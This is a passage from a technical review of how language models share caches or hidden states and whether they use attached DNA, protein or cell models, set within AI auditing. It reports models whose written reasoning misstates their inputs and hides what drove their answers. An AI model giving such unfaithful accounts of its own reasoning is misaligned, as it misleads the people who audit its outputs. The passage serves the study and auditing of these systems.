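Some systems avoid the problem of added weights by adding none. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, presents LatentMAS, in which several agents work in sequence without additional training. They are normally copies of one model with different roles, such as planner and critic. Each agent feeds its last hidden state, known as a "latent thought", back in as its next input for a number of steps instead of writing words. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places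 it in front of its own. When the agents are copies, a sender can contribute information from its prompt or the results of extra computation, but no knowledge that the receiver's weights lack.

KVComm, by Shi and colleagues, passes only the top-scoring 30% of the cache's layers. It scores each layer by its depth and by how much attention it receives on a set of sample questions.

*Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to CALM because it joins several frozen expert models by cross-attention between their hidden states. As with C2C's fuser, any gains could come from the trained connections rather than from the other models. The test described next could be adapted by swapping hidden states instead of caches.

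### How a mismatched cache tests the content

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS, KVComm and C2C by changing the cache that reaches the receiver and nothing else. Their main comparisons use four kinds of cache:

- correct: the cache that the sender built for this question
- mismatched: a cache that the sender built for another question in the same batch of 20
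- zeroed: a cache of the same shape in which every number is zero
- random: random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache in each layer

Zeroing a cache differs from removing it because each zeroed token still takes a share of the attention, though it adds nothing to the output. A key made of zeros gets an attention score of 0, and exp(0) is 1. Random numbers are even more disruptive, and with them LatentMAS answered almost no questions correctly on any benchmark. A system that fails with zeros or noise may do so because the receiver has never processed a cache like that, whatever the real cache contained.

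The mismatched cache removes this explanation. Each question in a batch of 20 gets the cache of a different question. The receiver still gets the same 20 caches, each as well formed as before, and only their pairing with the questions changes. If accuracy falls, the receiver must have been using something specific to the question. If accuracy stays the same, the receiver gains nothing from having the right cache, although it may still gain from having a cache at all.

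Unchanged accuracy has two possible explanations. The channel may carry no information specific to the question, or it may carry a good deal that the receiver does not need because it can answer alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the test both on tasks that the receiver cannot solve alone and on tasks that it can.

### Facts that only the sender knows

For the first kind, the sender reads a list of four facts about invented names. One fact might be that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question asking which of four names, labelled A to D, keeps "zevrlel". The program makes up new names for every question, so the receiver cannot have learned the answer in training. Without the list it can only guess, which would get about 125 of 500 questions right.

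With the correct cache, the receiver can find "zevrlel" among the sender's keys and values and answer C. A mismatched cache contains a different list and question, for which the right answer may be A. Cheng and colleagues added another control, in which the sender reads a list of the same form that does not contain the answer. They also put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt to confirm that it could answer when given them.

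The table shows the number of correct answers out of 500, as a range over three runs. LatentMAS and KVComm ran on Qwen3-8B, and C2C connected Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B.

| System | Correct cache | Mismatched cache | Irrelevant list | Zeroed cache | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 500 | 53–60 | 117–126 | 8–11 | 500 |
| KVComm | 153–165 | 111–117 | 106–127 | 119–126 | 499 |
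| C2C | 114–117 | 104–126 | 99–113 | 26–35 | 498–500 |

LatentMAS delivered the facts in every test. It scored at least 498 with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4, and between 420 and 431 with Mistral-Nemo-12B. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 500 both with the lists and with short paragraphs in their place.

With a mismatched cache, the receiver scored well below chance. In about 64% of these cases, it gave the letter that was correct for the question the cache came from, so it had evidently used the wrong cache to answer. But when the researchers also put the right facts in its prompt, it answered all 500 questions correctly even with a mismatched cache.

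The sender and receiver are the same model, so the sender's cache of the list is much like the one the receiver would have computed if the list had been in its own prompt. This makes the perfect score less surprising. The result is good evidence that LatentMAS passes on what the sender has read, but weaker evidence that it passes on "thoughts". When the system kept only the cache entries from the latent thoughts, and not those from the prompts, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both correct and mismatched caches. However, only about 19% of the outputs in this test contained a readable answer, so it does not show what information the latent thoughts carried.

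With KVComm, the correct cache beat the mismatched one by 7 to 11 points in each run. The effect is real but only about a tenth as large as with LatentMAS, measured against the irrelevant list. KVComm also benefited from having its layers selected using separate examples of the same task.

C2C showed no detectable transfer of the facts. The correct cache scored 2.0 and 0.6 points higher than the mismatched one in two runs, and 1.8 points lower in the third. Zeroing the cache reduced the score from about 115 to about 30, so a comparison with zeros alone would have suggested that the cache was carrying something important. The results were similar when the facts came in paragraphs.

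### Questions the receiver can answer alone

For the second kind of task, Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Each test had 500 questions and five runs. They decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 2.8 points between correct and mismatched caches as negligible, because LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain of 2.8% over exchanging text.

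Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of 2.8 points or more in either direction. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −2.8 and +2.8, with a stricter requirement when researchers test several tasks together. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the five combinations that the researchers also ran without any cache.

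| Model and test | No cache | Zeroed | Mismatched | Correct | Correct minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | +0.4 |

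All five passed the equivalence test, as did Qwen3-14B on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. The first row still shows a small benefit from the correct cache, which appeared in every run. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about one point lower with the correct cache than with a mismatched one on both benchmarks. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the model's results varied too much to pass the equivalence test.

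Qwen3-4B did best without a useful cache. On ARC-Challenge, it scored more than seven points lower with the correct cache than it did alone.

The margin of 2.8 points, an average over nine benchmarks, is generous because it exceeds every gain that LatentMAS's developers reported for the combinations that passed the test. Those gains ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the confidence interval of about one point either way still excludes the reported gain of 1.5. On MedQA, the reported gain was 0.3 points, and the audit cannot rule out that the content of the cache produced all of it. The developers' larger reported gains include 5.1 points on MBPP+, a programming benchmark that the audit left out because it has only 378 problems.

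The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, which the models may have memorised, and that would make the cache less necessary. But when the researchers repeated the comparison for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's official test questions, the correct cache scored 0.6 points lower than the mismatched one, with mixed results across runs.

### When almost any cache will do

On MedQA, zeroing the cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, from 75.2% to 60.5%, but replacing it with a cache about a different patient lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The zeroing control alone therefore can't show that the gain came from the sender's reasoning about each patient.

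The receiver scored 14.7 points more with the correct cache than with a zeroed one. It scored 3.7 points more with no cache than with the zeroed one, so the zeros did that much harm. A mismatched cache added another 10.6 points, and the correct cache added the last 0.4.

Some of the 10.6-point gain came from the format of the answers. The scoring program could not find an answer in 554 of the 2,500 responses that the receiver wrote without a cache, and counted them as wrong. With the correct cache, there were 34 such responses. Among responses with a readable answer, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with the correct cache. These figures do not prove that the cache made the model's medical judgement worse, because they cover different sets of questions and the unreadable responses may have been to harder ones. But they suggest that clearer instructions about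 format might achieve much of the same gain without a second agent.

Mistral-Nemo-12B is a more extreme case. Zeroing its cache lowered its GSM8K score by 78 points, but substituting a mismatched cache did not lower the score at all. If zeroing had been the only control, the channel would have looked indispensable.

### A second audit with a different result

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, carried out a similar audit of LatentMAS at about the same time. They divide the overall effect of a message into two parts:

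correct − none = (mismatched − none) + (correct − mismatched)

The first part is the effect of any well-formed message, and the second is what the right message adds. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored one point lower with the correct message than with none. A mismatched message lowered its score by 6.2 points, and replacing it with the correct one raised the score by 5.2. With Qwen3-8B, a mismatched message raised the score by 4.0 points, and replacing it with the correct one lowered the score by 2.3. Those samples had only 100 and 60 questions, so the results are much less precise than those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that the right cache added 1.5 points in the smaller model and nothing in the larger one.

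The result on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, is more important because the other audit did not include that test. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 15.0 points with the right messages and by 8.3 points with mismatched ones, so 6.7 points of the gain depended on receiving the right message. Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain with mismatched messages. Cheng and colleagues report only one MATH-500 run per model, so these results need repeating. If they hold up, the null results on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge may have occurred partly because those tests are easy for the receiver, which leaves a sender little to add.

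Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one the receiver produces for itself using the same amount of computation. This resembles the test of C2C with a copy of the receiver. A message can help because its content fits the question, even if the receiver could have produced that content itself.

They also separate what a message contains from what the receiver uses. Other researchers have looked mainly at the contents. For example, *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines four agents that exchange hidden states and finds that a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from these states which task the agents are doing and which role each agent has. The receiver may still not use this information.

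### Transfer when the receiver has not seen the question

C2C has a good defence against its result on private facts. During its training, both models always read the same text, and the fuser learned to improve the receiver's reading of that text, not to supply text it had never read. The audit also used only one released pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which Cheng and colleagues chose because its receiver matched the one in their other tests. In the original C2C paper, this pair appears only as a single point in a graph, with a small gain, whereas the large gains came from much smaller receivers. Cheng and colleagues' result shows that this version of C2C did not deliver this kind of private fact, and they do not claim that the large gains are illusory.

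*See What I See, Know What I Think*, first released in June 2026, reports the same weakness in C2C and describes a connector meant to overcome it. When the receiver could not see the question, C2C solved 0% to 3% of MATH-500 problems. The paper also explains why a shared question makes transfer look easier than it is. In an experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B, most of the 288 groups of keys and values in the cache were set to zero. When the receiver could see the question, ten groups were enough for 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, close to the 91.7% with all 288. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

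The new connector therefore learns to reproduce the whole cache. In the first stage of training, both models read the same text, and the connector learns to minimise

sum over all layers and groups of (converted cache − receiver's own cache)²

In the second stage, the connector trains on the receiver's answers, with the question visible to the receiver in some examples and hidden in others. Keys also encode each token's position, and the encoding differs between models, so the connector removes the sender's position code, converts what remains, and adds the receiver's.

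The researchers tested all six pairings of a sender with a different receiver from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. With the question hidden from them, the receivers scored between 81.6% and 91.4% on GSM8K and between 64.0% and 81.6% on MATH-500. A receiver cannot solve a mathematics problem without information about it, so that information must have come through the cache, and no mismatch test is needed to establish this.

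The cache may have delivered only the question, which the receiver then solved with its own abilities. Qwen3-4B scored 91.4% on GSM8K when it received the question from Qwen3-8B, and about 92% when it worked alone in the audit by Cheng and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it gives no reason to think that the larger model's skill came through with the question. Delivering a question through a cache is an engineering achievement, not a new ability.

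When both models could see the question, the connector beat text exchange on all three benchmarks related to its training, by 6 to 22 points on MATH-500. It did less well on the other benchmarks, with text exchange ahead on MMLU-Redux, and on MedQA for five of the six model pairs. The connector also worked from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, two models from different families. With the question hidden, the connector for that pair beat text exchange on the three benchmarks related to its training but lost on the other three.

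In an experiment closer to practical use, two senders each read a document without knowing the question, and a third model later answered a question that required both documents. With Qwen3-8B as the senders and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, 56.0% of the answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 35.9% when the receiver had all the documents as ordinary text. The researchers suggest that the form in which a model receives evidence matters, as well as whether the evidence is available. A simpler explanation is that the connector was trained on this particular task. The account of the experiment mentions no equivalent training for the text version.

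Information can also pass between two models without making the pair better than its stronger member, as in NinaXander.

### What an auditor can infer from these tests

An auditor cannot tell from a higher benchmark score what information a cache contains. Most of C2C's gain also appeared when the sender was a copy of the receiver, and most of the gain from LatentMAS's cache on MedQA also appeared when the cache was about the wrong patient. A developer who says that a connected medical model supplies the expertise should be able to show that the answers get worse when that model's cache comes from another case.

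A null result on ordinary benchmarks also doesn't show that a channel is empty. With Qwen3-8B, swapping LatentMAS's caches made no difference on GSM8K, but the same system and model delivered 500 out of 500 private facts. An auditor who saw only the GSM8K result might approve a channel that can pass confidential records from one agent to another. Attackers can already reconstruct private input from shared caches.

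Auditors should therefore include questions that the receiver can answer only with the sender's information, and should test the kind of information whose transfer worries them. Invented names are convenient because no model can have memorised them. But a connector that fails to pass on an invented name might still pass on an instruction, a person's diagnosis or the topic of a document, and C2C's result with invented names does not rule this out. Each new version of a connector also needs its own test, because retraining can change what it transmits.

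The most useful missing experiment is a mismatch test of C2C under the conditions it was designed for. Both models would read the same question, but the receiver would get a sender cache from a different question of the same length. The test would need to use a small receiver with large reported gains, and to cover both the ordinary fuser and the more complex one. If the gains remained, developers could probably replace the sender with extra trained layers in the receiver. If they disappeared, Fu and colleagues would have much better evidence for their explanation.

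## Whether language models use the biological models attached to them

Swapping caches between questions showed that a language model can score well without using what the other model computed about the question. Researchers have also joined language models to models trained on DNA, proteins or cells. Many of these systems receive written notes about the same gene or protein, so here too the language model may answer correctly without using the attached model.

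*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) tested six biological language models. Four depended on their biological input. The other two, BioReason and BioReason-Pro, scored about the same when the input was scrambled.

### How BioReason adds DNA to a prompt

Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *BioReason*, joined a language model to a model trained on DNA. One of the system's tasks is to predict which disease a genetic variant contributes to. Each question comes with two stretches of DNA, the usual sequence and the variant, which often differ by a single letter. Evo2, the DNA model, turns every letter into a vector h. Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *GenoMorph*, describe the next step, a projector like those that vision-language models use for image patches. Here it is a single trained matrix, W:

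u = W × h

The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the program replaces their vectors with the converted ones. In the version Fang and colleagues tested, h has 1,920 numbers and u has 2,048, so W has about 3.9 million trained weights. The two stretches of DNA take up 4,096 positions in the prompt.

The text after the DNA gives the chromosome, a pathway from the biological database KEGG, descriptions of the pathway's genes, and a question that names the gene that has the variant.

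BioReason keeps Evo2 frozen but trains the language model, first on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). It is therefore closely related to the systems in earlier sections, but it is not fully frozen as they are.

*BioReason* reports "major performance gains" in disease prediction. A later comparison by Halder and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the DNA input. A text-only version of the language model answered 89.0% of the questions correctly. BioReason answered 90.7% correctly after supervised fine-tuning and 82.8% after reinforcement learning. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 290 questions, which would mean the better BioReason version answered about five more questions correctly than the text-only model.

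### A version with the language model frozen

*BIOVERSE* (Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar connection in two stages. In the first, the biological model and the language model (Granite, with eight billion weights) stay frozen, and training changes only a small projection between them. The biological model compresses a whole protein, molecule or cell into one vector, which the projection converts into a single extra token. The second stage continues to train the projection and adds LoRA to the language model.

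The researchers tested BioVERSE on four tasks that require a written description of a protein. The table gives the average scores that another language model assigned to the answers. In the last two rows, the first stage only moved each protein's vector closer to the vector of a matching description, and the language model wrote no text during that stage.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Granite reads the protein sequence as text) | 0.03 |
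| Projection only, 100,000 iterations | 0.27 |
| The same, then 100,000 iterations with LoRA | 0.31 |
| Projection only, matched to text vectors, 30,000 iterations | 0.01 |
| The same, then 30,000 iterations with LoRA | 0.33 |

The second row, where the language model was frozen, shows that a connector can greatly improve an unchanged model's answers. Some of the gain may come from the extra token prompting the right style of answer regardless of the protein. But replacing the protein model with a much smaller one lowered the frozen score from 0.27 to 0.19, which suggests that the vector's content also mattered. Giving the language model a different protein's vector would test this more directly.

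### Six models with scrambled inputs

Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters in each DNA or protein sequence, recomputed the vectors, and left the text unchanged. For single cells, they scrambled the data on how active each gene is.

The table shows the results and those of a second test, in which the inputs contradicted each other. Each model has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. BioReason-Pro predicts protein functions, and its score, F_max, combines how many of its predictions are right with how many of the known functions it finds. ChatNT answers yes-or-no questions about DNA, such as whether a sequence contains a splice donor, a site where cells cut the RNA copy of a gene. Prot2Text-V2 describes proteins, and the last two models identify cell types.

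| Model | Attached model | Real input | Scrambled input | Answer followed, when inputs conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Evo2 | 0.847 | 0.847 | text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro | ESM3 | 0.855 | 0.856 | text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT | Nucleotide Transformer | 0.988 | 0.502 | not tested |
| Prot2Text-V2 | ESM2 | – | 0.177 lower | protein sequence, 97.0% |
| CellWhisperer | Geneformer | 0.98 | 0.53 | cell data, 96.1% |
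| C2S-Scale 27B | none | 0.446 | 0.351 | gene list, 93.7% |

The ChatNT figures are for splice donors, and the CellWhisperer scores are for one of five collections of cells. Prot2Text-V2's drop was measured on prompts without the protein's name or species. C2S-Scale is an example of a text interface. It reads a cell as a list of gene names, ordered by activity, and has no attached model.

ChatNT may have answered correctly on scrambled DNA despite its fall to 50%. Half the original sequences contained a splice donor, and scrambling probably destroyed most of these sites, so "no" may well have been the right answer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer for a scrambled sequence is poorly defined. The result still shows that ChatNT's answers depend on the DNA. Its language model is frozen, so a frozen language model can use a biological model attached to it.

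Scrambling the DNA changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers, while repeating an identical prompt changed none. Of the changed answers, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong disease to another. BioReason-Pro's list of predicted functions changed for 46.8% of 14,102 human proteins, and the score got better about as often as it got worse. In both systems, the attached model affected the output without making it more accurate.

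BioReason could do well on the disease benchmark without using DNA. Of the 1,449 questions, 1,284 have the same answer as every other question with identical text. Predicting each gene's most common disease in the training data, without using the DNA, gave the right answer to 93.2% of the test questions.

Fang and colleagues used a version of BioReason from *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), because the original team had released no trained version. Several of the original researchers also worked on that study. The original might behave differently, though it learned from the same kind of prompts. For BioReason-Pro, Fang and colleagues used the developers' own release.

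### When the DNA and the text disagree

Scrambled sequences, like random caches, are unnatural inputs. The conflict test avoids this problem by combining real inputs from two different cases.

Suppose case A is a variant in the gene PRNP that causes a prion disease, and case B is a variant in FUS that causes amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). BioReason answers both correctly. The researchers then build a new prompt with A's two stretches of DNA in the placeholders. The text comes from B, so it includes chromosome 16, the FUS pathway and the question of which disease this FUS variant contributes to. An answer of "prion disease" follows the DNA, "ALS" follows the text, and anything else counts as neither. BioReason's answers followed the text in 97.9% of 1,216 such prompts.

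There is some reason to follow the text here, since the question asks about FUS by name. A person who noticed the mismatch might assume that someone had attached the wrong DNA file. The conflict test therefore shows which input the model follows, but not whether the DNA would help if the text were less informative. Scrambling the DNA gives better evidence on that point. BioReason's accuracy stayed about the same with real and scrambled DNA, even when the researchers removed the pathway, the gene's name or both.

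BioReason-Pro's prompt includes a draft of the answer, a list of the protein's functions predicted by a separate model called GO-GPT. The *BioReason-Pro* preprint describes these predictions as a key input. When GO-GPT's list came from one protein and the rest of the input from another, the answer agreed with GO-GPT in 99.7% of cases. So BioReason-Pro relies on another specialist model, but the information that decides its answers arrives as readable text, not through the trained connector.

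### What probes find in the unused vectors

A language model may not use an attached biological model because the vectors from it contain nothing useful. To check this, Fang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors before and after the connector.

The 540 proteins came from families whose members differ in one property, such as DNA binding, so knowing a protein's family was not enough to predict the property. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a protein with the property gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

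| Property | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Delivery to a particular part of the cell | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

For DNA binding, the vectors that reached the language model supported much better predictions than the model itself made. For enzyme activity, the probe after the connector did slightly worse than BioReason-Pro, so there is no sign that the language model left much useful information unused.

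The evidence for BioReason is weaker. The researchers trained probes on the 165 questions where the text alone does not settle the disease. The probes were right 73.6% of the time before the connector and 73.5% after it, so the connector lost almost nothing. But choosing the most common disease for each text was right 70.8% of the time. The probes' advantage over that baseline came from PRNP, the gene in 98 of the questions, where they were right 85.5% of the time. This implies that they were right on only about 56% of the rest.

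In one series of BioReason versions, which differed in how much of the language model could change during training, accuracy on these questions ranged from about 42% to 58%. All of these versions scored below the text-only guess, so they were not making full use of the text either.

### Written reasoning that does not match the inputs

Both BioReason systems write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* page, the model explains its logic so that researchers can evaluate and question a prediction. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, also argues that written steps make decisions easier to audit, but it cites a medical model that was 95% accurate even though 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

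BioReason's reasoning begins by naming the DNA letters that changed, which is easy to check. Fang and colleagues looked at 111 questions in which one letter had replaced another. The version with reinforcement learning named the right pair 7.2% of the time, and the version without it 3.6%. The reinforcement learning version stated that T had changed to C in all 145 of its responses, including those for insertions and deletions, so it was right only when that was the actual change. It again gave this answer every time when the DNA was scrambled.

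Most of BioReason's training examples included the correct letters. The model learned to write a sentence in the right form, but not to get its content from the DNA. Its reasoning also gives the variant's exact position on the chromosome, although the prompt includes only the chromosome number and the two short stretches of DNA.

BioReason-Pro's reasoning had a different fault. The researchers studied 53 conflicts in which the family annotations came from protein B, while the vectors and GO-GPT's list came from protein A. The annotations implied a function that A does not have. All 53 explanations repeated the annotation, and 23 also described the function in their own words. One mentioned a part of the protein that recognises DNA. Yet none of the 53 final answers included the function. A reader of the explanation would have expected the answer to include it, and would not have learned that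 GO-GPT's list had determined the answer.

C2S-Scale's accuracy in choosing cell types fell from 45% to 41% when the researchers asked it to justify its choice. Between 63% and 85% of the genes it cited, depending on the collection of cells, were ribosomal genes, which are active in nearly all cells and do little to distinguish cell types. The first few genes it cited were more relevant.

### Whether training can increase use of the attached model

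More training of the usual kind did not help BioReason use DNA. Fang and colleagues compared 42 versions of it from the study by Fesser and colleagues, with two sizes of language model and different amounts of training. Accuracy varied widely, but the more accurate versions did not consistently gain more from real DNA than from scrambled DNA.

Fesser and colleagues found that long supervised fine-tuning kept improving accuracy on familiar pathways, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked early and then fell. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about five points. This gain does not establish that the model learned to reason from the DNA, because many questions about held-out pathways can be answered from the gene's name alone. Fang and colleagues examined 145 such questions and found that 139 named a gene that also appeared in training. A text-only rule that gave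 each gene its most common disease answered 91.7% of the 145 correctly.

Fan, Ma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about proteins in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*. They found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened superficial keyword patterns and added no new biological knowledge. They argue that predicting protein functions depends on outside knowledge, and propose instead that the language model call tools as it reasons.

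Whether a model uses its biological input may depend more on how much the training text reveals about the answer than on the amount of training. BioReason and BioReason-Pro were always trained with text that could predict the answer. ChatNT's questions contain no information about the particular sequence, so its training rewarded only the use of DNA. Prot2Text-V2's developers hid the protein's name in 80% of training examples, and independently hid the species in 80%, so the model usually had to rely on the sequence. ChatNT and Prot2Text-V2 both depend on their biological input, as do CellWhisperer and C2S-Scale, which were also trained without text that could predict the answer. Fang and colleagues present this only as an observation, because the six models differ in many other ways. Training BioReason twice, with gene names hidden in one run and visible in the other, would be a much better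 test.

Halder and colleagues came close to this experiment. They replaced every gene name with an anonymous symbol in the training and test questions. Accuracy fell to 49.3% with text alone and to 60.3% for BioReason after supervised fine-tuning. DNA seemed to add 11 points, compared with less than two when the names were visible. But after reinforcement learning, the advantage was only 2.4 points.

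Their own system, GenoMorph, reached 94.8% with anonymous names, which they take as evidence that it reasons from sequences and pathways. But each gene kept the same symbol in training and testing, so if "gene_1" goes with ALS in training, it usually does in the test too. The lookup table that scored 93.2% with real names would score the same after the renaming, so GenoMorph may have learned such a table better than BioReason did. Scrambling its DNA input would help to separate the two explanations.

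GenoMorph replaces BioReason's matrix with cross-attention. This change alone raised accuracy with real names from 90.7% to 93.1% but lowered accuracy with anonymous names from 60.3% to 55.9%. Accuracy with anonymous names rose to 90.3% only when the researchers also trained the language model to replace some of its written reasoning steps with hidden ones.

The design of the connector may limit how much information from the DNA reaches the language model. GenoMorph reverses the roles that text and image have in Flamingo, so the DNA supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. According to the paper's formula, the language model therefore receives a mixture of vectors from its own question, and the DNA affects only the proportions.

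Fang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They trained the language model to replace its usual long explanation with one line that named the changed letters, such as "A to T", before the disease, and they weighted errors in that line heavily. On 145 held-out questions, with 257 letters of DNA on each side of the comparison, the model named the right pair of letters 67.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 12.2% with scrambled DNA, so it now clearly depended on Evo2's vectors.

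Disease prediction still hardly used the DNA. Accuracy was 97.0% with real DNA and 2.1 points lower with scrambled DNA. A comparison model trained on the usual explanations scored 90.1% with real DNA and lost 0.2 points when the DNA was scrambled. Most of the improvement over that model remained with scrambled DNA, so it may have come from the shorter training target.

The model's ability to name the letters was also mostly limited to DNA it had seen in training. Of the 145 held-out questions, 135 used DNA that had appeared in training with different text. With the validation questions included, accuracy was 69.1% on familiar DNA and 14.8% on new DNA, where always naming the most common pair would have scored 11.1%. The model had mostly learned to recognise sequences and recall their edits, rather than to compare two sequences and find the difference.

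### Why unused information matters in an audit

Suppose a company attaches a protein model to a language model, and tests show that the composed system cannot tell toxic proteins from harmless ones. The connector may not be delivering the relevant information, or the language model may not be using it. If the information does reach the language model, someone who can train the system further might make it usable with a small update, in which case a test of current behaviour would understate what the system could soon do.

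This is an inference from the probe results, and none of these experiments involved a dangerous ability. BioVERSE gives it some support. After the first stage of training had matched protein vectors to text vectors, the system scored only 0.01, because the language model had not learned to use the protein vectors. A second stage of another 30,000 iterations raised the score to 0.33, but it also changed the projection, so it may have improved the information the language model received as well as the model's use of it.

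The auxiliary training of BioReason is evidence against this inference. Fang and colleagues trained the model specifically to read the changed letters, and it still did little better than a fixed guess on new DNA. The lack of effect on disease prediction is weaker evidence, because over 90% of those questions could already be answered from the text, which left little for the DNA to add. It is also unclear whether the vectors presented the changed letters in a usable form, because the probes had predicted diseases rather than letters.

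A successful probe is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of a hidden ability. A failed linear probe does not rule out the ability, since the information may be present in a more complicated form. The auditor could then fine-tune a copy of the system on the ability in question and test it on proteins or genomes that are not in the training data. This need not be expensive, as each of the auxiliary training runs used a single data-centre graphics card. However, it requires access to the weights of the language model and the connector, which an auditor who can only send prompts does not have.

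## Who tests an assembled system, and with what access

An auditor needs access to the weights to switch off a connector, swap the states that pass through it, or fine-tune a copy of the whole system. The weights of a composed system may belong to several organisations, each of which has tested only its own part.

Aerospace companies have audited how components from different suppliers work together since the 1960s. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why these audits matter. In an August 2026 review of AI audits, Davis and colleagues name two integration failures among the main causes: an update to how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft went into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering the software's errors.

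### How AI audits compare with aerospace audits

Davis and colleagues take three conditions from aerospace certification:

- The auditors are independent and come from outside the company.
- They follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification scheme.
- They test at the level where the fault would occur, so a possible fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

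The researchers screened 4,259 documents and included 58 in their review. Of these, 38 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method. Fewer than one in 20 refer to an established standard or certification, and about three-quarters rely on an internal approach. Most therefore do not meet the first two conditions.

According to the review, the documents do meet the third condition, because the review included only audits that went beyond the model. That judgment seems generous. The review also found that many documents present measurements of a model as measurements of the system. One is presented as an audit of systems that identify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reports only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases the model detects.

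The 58 documents cover three kinds of connection. Some audits examine connections between components within one AI system, for example whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format. Others examine how a system interacts with its surroundings, such as how doctors use its recommendations to decide whom to treat first. The rest examine connections between AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a separate model predicts risk from the summaries.

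A learned connector does not fit this scheme well because it joins two models inside a single system, without readable output between them. The review lists technical links such as model cards, programming interfaces and system prompts, but not trained weights that pass on hidden states.

The review found the least on links between systems. Only 17 of the 58 documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and the companies that supplied and integrated a model rarely worked together to trace risks from one to the other. The searches ended in November 2024, before most of the work on shared caches, so the review cannot show whether practice has improved since.

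### Effects that cross company boundaries

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) is a conceptual paper, without experiments, about what happens when different organisations control different parts of a system. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way the effects of these parts build on one another.

One of their examples is a company's mental health chatbot for its employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) receives the crisis plan and writes a response to match. The company receives a formal report about someone who may only have had a stressful day.

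Testing the language model alone would probably find nothing wrong, since its response suited the plan it received, while testing the finished chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not which part caused it. Neumann and Singh argue that current audits mostly take one of these two forms and so miss the interactions between parts. Open weights solve only part of the problem, because the prompts, filters and outside services around an open model can remain hidden.

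The paper does not measure how often such effects occur. Access is still a problem, because even an independent auditor with an excellent standard cannot examine parts that nobody will hand over. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This dependence limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

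### A firm that joins two models

Suppose a small biotechnology firm wants a system that answers questions about proteins. It downloads an open-weight language model with eight billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. It licenses a protein model with two billion weights from another company, and the licence forbids sharing those weights. The firm freezes both models and trains a connector with 200 million weights on one billion tokens of protein data and text. It then sells access to the composed system, which runs on rented servers.

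The table lists what an auditor would need.

| What the auditor needs | Who holds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's weights | Anyone can download them | Comparing the original model with the composed system |
| Protein model's weights | Its owner, and the firm under licence | Giving the system states from the wrong protein (a mismatch test) |
| Connector's weights | The firm | Switching the connector off, probing its output and fine-tuning a copy |
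| Connector's training data | The firm | Choosing proteins the connector has not seen, and checking whether the text revealed the answers |
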